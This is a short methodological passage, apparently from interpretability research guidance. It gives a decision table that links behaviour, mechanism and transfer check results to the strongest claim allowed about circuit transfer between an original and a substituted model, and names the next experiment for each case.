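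When choosing which claim to make, the researcher should treat a check as failed if it was not run or gave an unclear result. The next experiment should then be that check. If the transfer result is unclear, the researcher should report its uncertainty interval and collect more data before using the table.

| Behaviour check | Mechanism check | Transfer | Strongest claim allowed | Next experiment |
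|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Positive | The circuit transfers in the original model, for the inputs and interventions tested. | Replace the features' values with values from other prompts, then repeat with a different type of substitute. |
| Pass | Pass | Null | A circuit of this size does not transfer within the parts of the model that the substitute makes readable. | Enlarge the circuit and test for backup routes, with attention free to change. |
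| Pass | Fail | Positive | The circuit transfers in the substituted model. | Make the same interventions in the original model, holding intermediate features fixed to look for skipped steps. |
| Pass | Fail | Null | The circuit does not transfer in the substituted model. The original may still reuse its own mechanism. | Test a circuit made of the original model's components. |
| Fail | Pass | Positive | The circuit accounts for part of the behaviour that the substitute kept. | Find the sites and prompts where the behaviour was lost, and report both percentages. |
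| Fail | Pass | Null | No claim about transfer. | Use fewer substitutes until the behaviour check passes, then repeat the transfer test. |
| Fail | Fail | Positive | The circuit can produce the output in the substituted model. | Look for a shortcut in the substitute, then replace it and start again. |
| Fail | Fail | Null | The substitute is unsuitable for this behaviour. | Retrain or replace the substitute before testing any circuit. |
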